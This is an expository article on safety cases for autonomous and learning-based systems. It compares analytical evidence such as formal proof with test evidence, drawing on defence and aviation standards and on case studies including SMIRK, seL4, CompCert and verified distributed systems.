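# Analytical and Test Evidence in Safety Cases for Autonomous and Learning-Based Systems

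## What a safety case is and what evidence it uses

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The developer or operator of a hazardous system writes it, and a regulator or customer reads it before letting the system into service. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Before safety cases, regulators mostly wrote detailed codes, and operators claimed safety by complying with them. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes how the burden then moved to the operators, who now have to construct and defend their own argument.

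Compliance with a code works well where a technology is stable and the code rests on long experience. For faster-moving technologies, an explicit argument has the advantage of leaving room for new ways of reaching the same goal, as Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra point out in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. Driverless cars are a current example. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises one of the texts before the forum as requiring manufacturers to document a safety case and to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits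 Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

### The definition

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-56, Issue 4, 2007) defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a given application and environment. The ministry's current guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), keeps this definition.

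A hazard is a physical situation or system state that may lead to an accident, and risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. In a safety case, a system counts as safe when the contractor has shown that its risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The system must also meet any fixed safety rules that apply, but the safety case does not claim that accidents are impossible.

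The standard does not define its three adjectives individually, but its clauses indicate what they mean. "Compelling" applies mainly to the evidence. Contractors must supply objective evidence where they can. The amount must match the potential risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances, so a new kind of system needs more evidence than a familiar one with the same risk. The evidence must also be diverse, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument.

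"Comprehensible" means that the reader can follow the argument. Kelly reports that the safety cases he reviewed often contained hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of component failures) with little explanation of how they related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess the argument.

"Valid" means that the conclusion follows from the evidence and both concern the system people actually operate, where they operate it. Kelly suggests trying to argue that an ordinary house brick is safe, which nobody can do without stating how it will be used. A safety case can also stop being valid. The standard requires the contractor to collect data from use and, if the data refute the safety case, to fix the system and revise the case.

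A safety case can have all the expected sections and still fail to identify serious hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had "missed the key dangers". Hawkins attributes weak safety cases partly to confirmation bias. People who start from the conclusion that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports it.

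### One small example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows how the parts of a safety case fit together. It presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians. When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead on a rural road, a neural network uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. If the network decides it is, SMIRK brakes at full power. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car.

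A claim is a statement about the system that the argument sets out to establish. SMIRK's top claim is that the system brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this claim according to two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for nothing, which can kill too, and which the driver has no chance to counteract. Each hazard led to its own requirements on the network, and the team then put numbers on them. For objects less than four seconds from collision, these include:

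- a miss rate of at most 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres;
- a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% per image within 80 metres;
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than one image.

The evidence includes test results on images that were not used in training, and runs of the whole system in the simulator. The argument is the reasoning that connects these results to the claim. For example, a 7% miss rate can be acceptable in a safety device because, at ten images a second, the network processes about 40 images of a pedestrian in four seconds, so an isolated miss hardly matters. A run of misses is much more dangerous, and the five-image requirement addresses that danger. It is also stricter than the miss-rate requirement. If a network missed 7% of images independently at every distance, it would miss two or more images in about 4% of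 five-image sequences, while the requirement allows 1%.

SMIRK also has a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches a system in operation and triggers a safe action when the system is about to break a limit. This monitor, called a safety cage, rejects images that do not resemble the training data. This helps prevent unnecessary braking, but it could also stop the system from braking for an oddly dressed pedestrian, so the monitor needs its own evidence. The full safety case for this one component, in a deliberately narrow set of road conditions, has 34 separate items.

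Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Hawkins calls the most commonly used, claims are "goals", a "strategy" explains how one goal breaks down into several, and items of evidence are "solutions". Other symbols give context, such as what "imminent" means. The other common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false. Both notations build on the work of Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s analysed an argument into a claim, the facts offered for it and the general rule that permits the step from the facts to the claim. Which notation engineers choose matters much less than whether they show that step in the diagram.

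### Kinds of evidence and kinds of argument

Analytical evidence comes from reasoning about a model, a design or code. Examples include calculating the longest time a program can take and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof, usually by machine, that a model or program satisfies a precisely written property. Test evidence comes from running all or part of the system on chosen or sampled inputs and checking the results. This requires a test oracle, a means of determining whether each output is correct. For a pedestrian detector, the labels on the test images can serve as the oracle. Both proofs and tests need a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, and neither can reveal that the specification is wrong unless someone compares it with the world.

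Demonstration is evidence from behaviour observed in trials, simulation or service. Process evidence describes who developed the system and how, and it bears on safety only indirectly. Safety cases also use expert judgement.

Adelard classifies arguments by the reasoning that links evidence to claim:

- A deterministic argument applies fixed rules and ends in "true" or "false", given some assumptions. Proofs belong here, and so do exhaustive tests, because an engineer who has tried every possible input has nothing left to extrapolate.
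- A probabilistic argument ends in a number, such as the mean time to failure, and relies on statistics.
- A qualitative argument appeals to rules with an indirect link to the property in question, for example compliance with a quality-management standard, or to the skill and experience of staff.

A safety case for the braking car could use all three kinds of argument. An analysis might show that the brake command always leaves the computer within a fixed time of the camera image. A statistical test would estimate the miss rate. Evidence that the developer followed a recognised process would support the belief that nobody had skipped a step. In *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) base the choice on the type of claim. Reliability claims normally need statistics, while claims about ease of maintenance may rest on codes of practice. Other things being equal,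 Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones and probabilistic to qualitative ones, much like the order in the defence ministry's guidance.

A deterministic argument can depend on assumptions that are only probably true. Bishop and Bloomfield (1995), in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, give the example of a proof that a plant is safe provided that at least two feed pumps are always available. The proof does not show how often the pumps break down, so that probability has to be calculated separately and used to qualify the safety claim.

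Evidence also differs in its role. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, call evidence direct if it shows that the software meets a safety goal, and backing if it shows that the direct evidence is sound. In their example, a program must never deliver its output late. The calculated worst-case execution time is direct evidence, and records showing that competent people did the calculation for the delivered version are backing evidence. Every claim at the bottom of the argument normally needs both. They add a third type, reinforcement evidence, for goals that direct evidence cannot fully support on its own. A good service record might be used this way.

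For the braking car, the measured miss rate is direct evidence. Proof that no test image was in the training set is backing evidence, and without it the miss rate is very weak evidence. Hawkins recommends separating the argument about hazards from the argument for trusting it, because cases that mix the two become long and make the reasoning about risk hard to find.

### Faults, failure rates and confidence

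A random failure occurs when a physical part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time, and replacing it with a new part of the same design fixes the problem. A systematic fault is a fault in specification, design or training that causes failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. Replacing the part does not help because the new one has the same fault, and running a second copy of a program gives no protection for the same reason. Bishop and Bloomfield note that all software faults are systematic.

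It may seem odd, then, to give a probability of failure for software at all. The chance comes from the inputs. A fault can sit in a program for years without effect until the right situation comes along. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and situations that a system meets in use. If P(x) is the probability that a demand on the system presents situation x, and f(x) is 1 where the system fails and 0 where it works, then

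probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) · f(x),

with the sum running over all situations. This is the chance that the system fails when a randomly chosen demand arrives. For emergency braking, a demand is an imminent collision with a pedestrian. For functions that work continuously, such as steering, a rate per hour or per kilometre makes more sense.

The system's faults determine f, while where and how it is used determine P. Suppose a detector fails on every pedestrian carrying an open umbrella and on nobody else. In a dry town, where one demand in 10,000 involves an open umbrella, its probability of failure on demand is 0.0001. In a wet city, where one demand in 100 does, the same software's probability is 0.01, a hundred times higher. A failure rate measured under one operational profile can therefore be badly wrong for another.

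The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, in which an autonomous system is meant to work. It sets the limits of permitted use, while the profile describes how often each situation arises. Both towns could lie inside the same domain. A safety case that states only the domain does not give readers enough information to interpret a failure rate.

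Confidence in a safety claim is separate from the failure rate it states. For example, a developer might claim that a car fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 and, given the evidence, be 95% confident that the claim is true. More testing can raise that confidence without making the car any safer. A developer can also claim a very low failure rate on very little evidence, and a reader who sees only the rate will not notice how weak the support is. Even a proof does not justify complete confidence, because it may rest on a wrong model of the hardware.

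A defeater is a stated reason for doubting a claim, an inference or an item of evidence. It may contradict the claim, as a recorded failure would, or only weaken the support for it. Borg and colleagues found a defeater of the second kind in their own work on SMIRK, where the use of synthetic images from a simulator particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, the ones without pedestrians. SMIRK's false alarm rate may therefore be accurate for the simulator but a poor guide to real roads, which have dogs, bins and traffic cones.

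### What changes when a system learns from data

With conventional software, one engineer can write down what the program must do and another can read the code to check that it does it. Both steps are harder with a learned system. Nobody can specify pixel by pixel what a pedestrian looks like, so the SMIRK team specified error rates and distances and left the rest to example images. The data partly replace the written specification, and a gap in them can become a systematic fault. The team therefore wrote data requirements and formally inspected them, as it did with the system requirements. A trained network consists largely of arithmetic with numbers set by training, so reading every line of code will not reveal why it mistook a traffic cone for a person. SMIRK's network does not explain its outputs either. Reviewers can still read the conventional code around it, including the time-to-collision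 calculation and the braking command.

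## Why some safety standards rank analysis above testing

In 1997 the UK Ministry of Defence published Issue 2 of Defence Standard 00-55, which governed safety-related software and stressed formal techniques. Besides testing the software, developers had to specify and design it in mathematical notation and examine the code by static analysis, which means checking it without running it. Ten years later, Issue 4 of the ministry's general safety standard, 00-56, left the choice of methods to the contractor, although its guidance reportedly still put analytical evidence first.

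The arguments for ranking analysis above testing are strong for claims that cover every possible input, but much weaker for claims about a failure rate or the behaviour of the physical system.

### From prescribed methods to a free choice

According to Weaver and colleagues, most software safety standards set out a development process for each integrity level, a grade that reflects how much safety depends on the software. The developer then argues that the software is fit for use, mainly by showing that the process complied with the standard, and adds test results and other evidence in support. The standard 00-55 was prescriptive in this way.

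Industrial experience with the ministry's standards prompted suggestions for change, and McDermid's *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* summarises the reviews and the plans for reworking 00-56. The ministry released the result, Issue 3, in January 2005. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, Issue 3 stopped mandating specific processes and required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. Hamilton saw the extra flexibility as especially useful for systems that contain commercial off-the-shelf products. A buyer often cannot see such a product's source code, so a rule requiring proofs about the code would exclude the product however well it had performed.

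The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), 00-56 was expected to take over as the source of guidance on software, but that guidance "proved elusive". In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues give the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter as an example of the consequences. Its project team had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. Their "standard of best practice" was one attempt to provide the missing guidance. Meanwhile, 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards, and the ministry eventually decided to re-issue it.

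The mandatory part of Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4 does not rank kinds of evidence. If a requirement exists to reduce a risk, the quantity and quality of its evidence must match the size of the reduction. The contractor must also agree a strategy for diverse evidence with the duty holder, the Ministry of Defence official responsible for the system's safety management. Issue 4 does rank ways of reducing risk. Contractors should first try to eliminate a hazard, then to reduce the risk by engineering, and only then rely on what people do. Evans and Kelly (2008), in *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4 and Civil Standards*, identified four key principles in Issue 4, covering risk management, proportionate evidence, traceable arguments and safety management, but no ranking of evidence.

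Catherine Menon, Richard Hawkins and John McDermid reported in 2009 that Issue 4 lists five categories of evidence in order of importance, with analytical evidence preferred. Part 1 contains no such list, so the order presumably comes from Part 2, which is guidance that contractors need not follow. Their account is second-hand, so the exact wording of the categories and the reasons for their order would have to be checked in Part 2.

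Part 2 relates the depth of a safety case to uncertainty as well as risk. In its scope statement, the Ministry of Defence distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar problems, and familiar from unfamiliar solutions. A ship's stability certificate deals with a familiar problem in a familiar way and needs little analysis. Automating a task that people used to do by hand is an unfamiliar solution to a familiar problem, and the contractor must justify why it is acceptable in the setting where people will use it. Driverless cars fit that description well. A general ranking of evidence types helps little with this justification, because the ranking does not depend on where the system will operate.

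### The case for putting analysis first

Analysis can cover every input within its model, which testing usually cannot do. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than half a million years. A proof can cover them all at once because it is derived from the operations the program performs on any input.

The other main argument is that software is discontinuous. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will also hold a 30-tonne one, so a single load test supports a claim about all lighter loads. The US National Academies' 2007 report *Software for Dependable Systems* points out that software doesn't allow this kind of inference, because passing one test is little evidence of correct behaviour on nearby inputs.

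Suppose a braking system stores the distance to an object in millimetres as a 16-bit signed number, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. The system handles an object 32.767 metres away correctly. If the object is one millimetre further away, the number overflows to −32,768, and the system places the object 32.768 metres behind the car. Tests at 10, 20 and 30 metres all pass without revealing the fault.

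A static analysis tool can find this fault without trying any particular distance. It compares the range of distances the radar can report with the range the variable can hold, and warns that the variable cannot hold them all. However, the tool's results hold only within its model. If an engineer specifies in the model that the radar never reports a distance above 30 metres, the analysis will correctly show that no overflow can occur. Fitting a longer-range radar would then make that result false, even if the code stayed the same.

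Testers often divide the inputs into groups that the program treats alike and try a few from each group. In the braking example, every distance passes through the same lines of code, so this method could easily put 20 metres and 33 metres in one group. A tester who knew the size of the variable would catch the fault by trying values on both sides of the limit, but would have learned where to look by analysing the code.

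The discontinuity argument is also weaker against random testing than against a few chosen tests. If one object in 50 that the car meets is more than 32.767 metres away when the system first measures the distance, a tester who draws 500 distances at random from the operational profile will almost certainly include some of these and reveal the overflow. The tester generalises from a sample to a proportion, so needs no assumption about nearby inputs. Random testing would probably miss a fault that only one input in four billion triggers, but such a fault would add almost nothing to the failure rate unless that input were common in use. The number of tests needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate is a separate and severe problem.

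So discontinuity justifies preferring analysis for claims that something never happens. But testing on a representative sample directly addresses claims about how often a system fails, such as that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Claims about the miss rate of SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system, are of this kind.

### Replicability and double counting

Another reason to prefer analysis is that other people can repeat it and get the same result. Two engineers who run the same proof checker on the same files should get the same answer. In Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence applied a similar idea to risk estimates by requiring contractors to record the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind each estimate, so that others could review and reconstruct it.

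The argument from replicability is weaker than it first appears. A road trial is hard to repeat exactly because traffic and light change from day to day. A bench test that feeds recorded images to a program is much easier to repeat, and normally gives the same output every time unless the program depends on chance or exact timing. Some analyses are also hard to repeat, since two teams that list the hazards of a new vehicle by hand will probably produce different lists. Replicability therefore favours evidence that a machine can check over evidence that depends on human judgement, and both analysis and testing include some of each. A repeatable result can also be wrong, as when the tool with the wrong radar range passes the faulty code on every run.

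Menon, Hawkins and McDermid discuss four factors for weighing evidence. Roughly, replicability is whether another team would get the same result, trustworthiness is whether the people and tools behind the evidence deserve belief, scope is which properties the evidence addresses, and coverage is how much of the system or its input space it reaches. They also warn against double counting. If analysis ranks first because it is replicable, an assessor should not credit it for both its rank and its replicability.

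Suppose an assessor gives a proof 5 for replicability and 2 for scope, and gives a test campaign 3 for replicability and 4 for scope, so both total 7. If the assessor adds a point to the proof because it belongs to the preferred category, the proof ranks higher even though the assessor has learned nothing new about either item.

A defender of the ranking could reply that it is meant for the start of a project, when no evidence exists yet and the contractor has to decide what to pay for. A rule that analysis usually gives the strongest support helps with that decision. Once the results are in, the assessor can judge each item on its own merits and ignore its category. This reply seems right, but it makes the ranking a planning aid, a much smaller role than deciding whether the finished evidence is good enough.

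### Properties that an analysis may not reach

A proof that a program computes the right answer normally doesn't establish how long the computation takes. A car can still kill someone if a correct brake command arrives a second late. The time depends on the processor, which data are already in its fast memory, and what other programs are running. A mathematical description of the source code usually omits all of these.

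Engineers can respond with a different analysis, which calculates the worst-case execution time from a model of the processor. Suppose the deadline is 10 milliseconds and the calculation gives an upper limit of 9. If the longest run in testing takes 6 milliseconds, the true worst case lies between 6 and 9, provided the processor model is right. Testing alone cannot supply the upper limit, because a slower run may still be possible. But measurements can test the model, since a single run of 9.5 milliseconds would refute the calculation even though the program had met its deadline.

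The choice of requirements is a harder problem for analysis. Menon and colleagues list four things that a software safety argument must demonstrate:

- the safety requirements are complete and accurate for controlling the software's contribution to hazards;
- the software satisfies them;
- each requirement traces back to a hazard and forward through the design to the code;
- the software and its development have the basic qualities that make the evidence trustworthy, such as freedom from divide-by-zero errors and proper version control.

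Analysis works best for showing that software satisfies a precise requirement and for ruling out divide-by-zero errors. It is far less useful for showing that the requirements are complete, because a proof, like an ordinary test, only checks the software against the requirements as written. If the engineers forgot about people in wheelchairs, a trial on public roads might reveal the omission. The case for observing the system in the real world is therefore strongest where the engineers' understanding of that world is incomplete.

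Menon and colleagues define an assurance deficit as any uncertainty or missing information that reduces confidence in a claim. They judge a deficit by how important the claim is to the whole safety argument and how much the missing information would raise confidence in it. If the deficit's effect on confidence is negligible, the developer can leave it alone. If the effect is too large to justify under any circumstances, the developer must remove the deficit. In between, the developer may accept the deficit only if the cost of removing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. They describe the result as "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", by analogy with the rule for reducing risk.

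The same deficit can be negligible in one system and intolerable in another. Menon and colleagues conclude that nobody can declare in advance that an argument pattern is sufficient for a particular kind of claim, and that engineers must adapt it to each application. A fixed ranking of evidence has the same problem. A team that has a proof of its braking logic but has never run the program on the car's own computer would learn more from an afternoon of tests there than from a second proof. If a team has a year of successful tests but hasn't checked whether a 16-bit variable can overflow, it needs an analysis.

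Standish (2020), in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, also argues that if assessors accept only certain types of evidence, such as process evidence, they may exclude some technical solutions altogether. He proposes describing each item of evidence by a set of attributes, including its relationship to other items, and weighing what it adds against cost and time. In defence case studies, he found that diverse evidence could achieve a level of compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. This does not establish that the resulting systems are equally safe, but it does suggest that assessors can judge mixed evidence without first ranking the types.

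### How aircraft and industrial standards treat the same question

DO-178C, the 2011 guidance that developers follow to get aircraft software certified, relies mostly on reviews and tests. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The number of objectives rises from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. The guidance distinguishes analyses, which give repeatable evidence of correctness, from reviews, which give a qualitative assessment. Menon, Hawkins and McDermid discuss repeatability as a merit of analysis, but in DO-178C it does not make analysis a substitute for testing.

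Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both ways. At level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can affect the outcome on its own. If the code brakes only when three conditions all hold, four well-chosen tests can show this, whereas testing every combination takes eight. Measuring coverage exposes code that no requirement explains and requirements that lack tests. Full coverage does not guarantee that a test finds the 16-bit overflow, because a run at 20 metres executes the same statement as a run at 33 metres. DO-178C therefore also calls for tests with boundary values and abnormal inputs, though the tester must still identify the boundaries.

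A supplement, DO-333, lets developers use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests, under conditions that address several of the objections to analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when the property might not. The developer must justify every assumption in the analysis. If the proof concerns source code, the developer must also show that the property also holds for the compiled program that runs on the aircraft. Some tests on the target computer are still necessary, because a proof about the software does not show that it works with the actual hardware.

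IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, takes yet another approach. Its tables rate techniques at four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. In the 2010 edition, the ratings for software verification include these:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
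| Static analysis | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to give a reason. Formal proof is never rated above testing here, and equals it only at SIL 4. Static analysis, which also counts as analytical evidence, has the same rating as testing at every SIL.

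This does not directly contradict the ranking in 00-56. IEC 61508 advises developers on which techniques to use, and that advice can reasonably reflect cost and how many people can write proofs. The defence guidance, as Menon, Hawkins and McDermid report it, ranks evidence by importance. A proof might be the strongest evidence available for a claim and still not be worth the cost on a low-risk system. But the civil standards do give reason to doubt that safety engineers agree on the defence ranking. At the highest levels of both DO-178C and IEC 61508, developers are expected to examine the code and also to run it.

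### The 2023 defence standards

On 14 October 2023, the Ministry of Defence issued new versions of both parts of the standard it now writes as 00-056. In Part 1, it changed every "should" requirement to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. Part 2 remains guidance. The ministry uses "shall" and "should" interchangeably in that part and explicitly tells readers not to infer precedence or necessity from either word. Any ranking of evidence in Part 2 would therefore be advice.

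It is unclear whether such an order survives. Neither table of contents has a heading for it, but a ranking could still appear in a clause on satisfying requirements or an annex on integrity. There is clearly more room for other standards. Part 2 refers to a renewed 00-055, now a standard for "programmable elements", and has an annex on adopting IEC 61508. Under Part 1, a contractor who uses an alternative standard must ensure that its safety management requirements are equivalent and produce equivalent evidence. A contractor can therefore use IEC 61508 in a defence safety case, including its tables that rate testing at least as highly as formal proof at every level.

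## What proofs of conventional software have delivered

A formal proof of a program has four parts: a mathematical model of the program, a property that the model should have, some assumptions, and a tool that checks the reasoning. Suppose a car averages two radar distances, A and B, in millimetres by computing (A + B)/2 on a processor that uses 16-bit signed integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. The property is that the calculation never overflows. If the engineers assume that every reading lies between 0 and 16,000, the sum cannot exceed 32,000, so the property holds. Without that assumption the property cannot be proved, because readings of 20,000 and 30,000 add up to 50,000, which overflows even though their average of 25,000 would fit.

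Even after the tool has accepted the proof, the calculation can go wrong in the real car for four reasons:

- The property is wrong. If one radar has detected a cyclist and the other a wall, their average is useless even though nothing overflows.
- The model differs from the system. The source code may be fine, but a faulty compiler may turn it into the wrong instructions.
- An assumption is false. The radar reports a distance of 20,000.
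- The tool is faulty and has accepted reasoning that contains a mistake.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that a proof establishes something only about the model. No proof can settle whether the model matches the deployed system, because that is an empirical question.

### How the gaps cause failures

Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* gives a simplified account of a 1993 accident in which an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. The designers wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so they required the software to disable it unless the wheels were turning. On the wet runway the aircraft aquaplaned, the wheels did not turn, and the software disabled reverse thrust. The software met its requirement, so proving that it did would not have prevented the overrun.

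The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives an example of a false assumption. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable on that rocket, but engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the operating environment no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

Differences between a model and the hardware can go unnoticed for years. Models normally assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in a row-hammer attack, the attacker changes cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. Many processors continue past a safety check before they have its result, which leaves traces in the cache that could not occur in a simpler model. The Spectre attack, disclosed in 2018, exploits this behaviour.

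Reading a model does not always show whether it is accurate enough for a proof. Murray and van Oorschot examined a model of ARM processor instructions of about 7,000 lines. ARM's manual leaves some results "unknown", so they can vary from moment to moment, but the model gives them one fixed value. Someone could therefore use the model to prove that an instruction always produces the same unknown value, which is almost certainly false of real chips. Murray and van Oorschot think the difference is harmless for the properties that researchers had proved with this model. Whether a model is accurate enough can therefore depend on the property being proved.

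### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification states. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 of the lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it.

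The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a detailed design, and the C code. They then proved that every step the C code can take matches a step in the design, and that every step in the design matches one in the specification. Much of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type.

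Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, of which about 9 went into tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a similar kernel to take about 6. Changes can also take a lot of work to verify. Updating the proof for a simple new system call took less than a week, but another change, which touched less than 5% of the code, affected many invariants, and re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year. That much work would be a serious burden for a product with frequent updates.

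Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the code. The team found another 144 through the proof, which shows how many faults can survive ordinary use. The ratio of the two counts doesn't measure how much better proof is than testing, because the earlier use was not a planned test campaign and the 16 defects were already known when the proof began. Most of the 144 were simple slips, and many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. In one case, the hardware returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was active, but one line of code checked for zero.

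Murray and van Oorschot counted more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The project itself makes no such claim. The current list of assumptions, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, includes these:

- The assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct, and so is its handling of the processor's caches.
- The hardware works as the model predicts.
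- About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into a correct starting state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.
- A partly informal argument about the kernel's own memory accesses has no holes.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model contains every channel through which information can flow. The developers know that this is untrue, because the model leaves out timing.

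The proof also depends on the consistency of the underlying logic and on the proof checker, but the developers consider both much less likely to fail. In 2009 they had to trust the compiler too. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted on supported processors.

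The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. In the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the parts that depend on assumptions about hardware. This is the developers' own record, but the source code is public, so outsiders have had the chance to contradict it.

### The CompCert compiler

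CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires. Outsiders have tested it much harder than ordinary users would. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A valid program should give the same output with every compiler, so a disagreement reveals a fault without another test oracle. In three years they reported more than 325 new faults. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

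The team also found faults in CompCert. Six were wrong-code faults in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. One caused an incorrect comparison between −1 and a small positive number. Two further faults came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a field in one instruction. CompCert put larger numbers in the field, but the next tool in the chain rejected them.

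After about six years of processor time, the team had found no faults in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the program. All the other compilers had faults there. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which the team could not find a wrong-code fault using Csmith. By then, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to some of the front-end code, partly because of the team's reports.

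This is strong evidence for the proof, but it has limits. Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so the tests could not expose faults in how CompCert handles them. An unverified compiler can also pass such tests. By 2011 the team had reported 202 faults in LLVM, a widely used unverified compiler. In July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, reported that a million overnight tests of LLVM had produced no crashes or mistranslations. Years of testing and fixing can evidently remove the faults that a particular generator is likely to trigger. A proof also gives a reason to expect correct results on programs that the generator cannot produce.

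### Three distributed systems

The most detailed account of where verified software still fails comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data. Through code review and testing they found 16 faults:

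| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | When the network duplicated a message, a Chapar server applied an old update again and could overwrite newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out carrying out the same request twice |
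| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

All 11 faults in the shim layer were mismatches between how this layer behaved and the behaviour the verified code relied on. In Verdi, for example, the developers assumed that a server would always receive a client's request in one piece. When only part of a request arrived, the server crashed. The faults in the tools show that scripts and libraries around the proof checker can also cause an incorrect program to pass.

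Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for faults in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They found none, and they contrast this with the many protocol faults recorded for mature unverified systems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list reply, objects that a fair comparison would ask which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is sound, and three prototypes are too few to answer that question, but the objection does not affect the finding about where the remaining faults were.

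Antithesis' more recent *finding bugs in raft implementations* concerns Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. It attributes faults in Raft-based software to the step from the formal specification to working code, because the specification is incomplete and programmers rely on their own assumptions when they turn it into a product. Antithesis has an interest in this conclusion because it sells testing services, but the conclusion agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found.

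### Proof and testing on the same project

A project manager also needs to know whether a month of proof finds more faults than a month of testing. The best-known comparison comes from SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are outside the safe limits for helicopter operations. Praxis Critical Systems wrote the software under the 1991 interim version of Defence Standard 00-55, which required formal methods. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), King, Hammond and colleagues compared the faults found in each phase with the effort spent on that phase.

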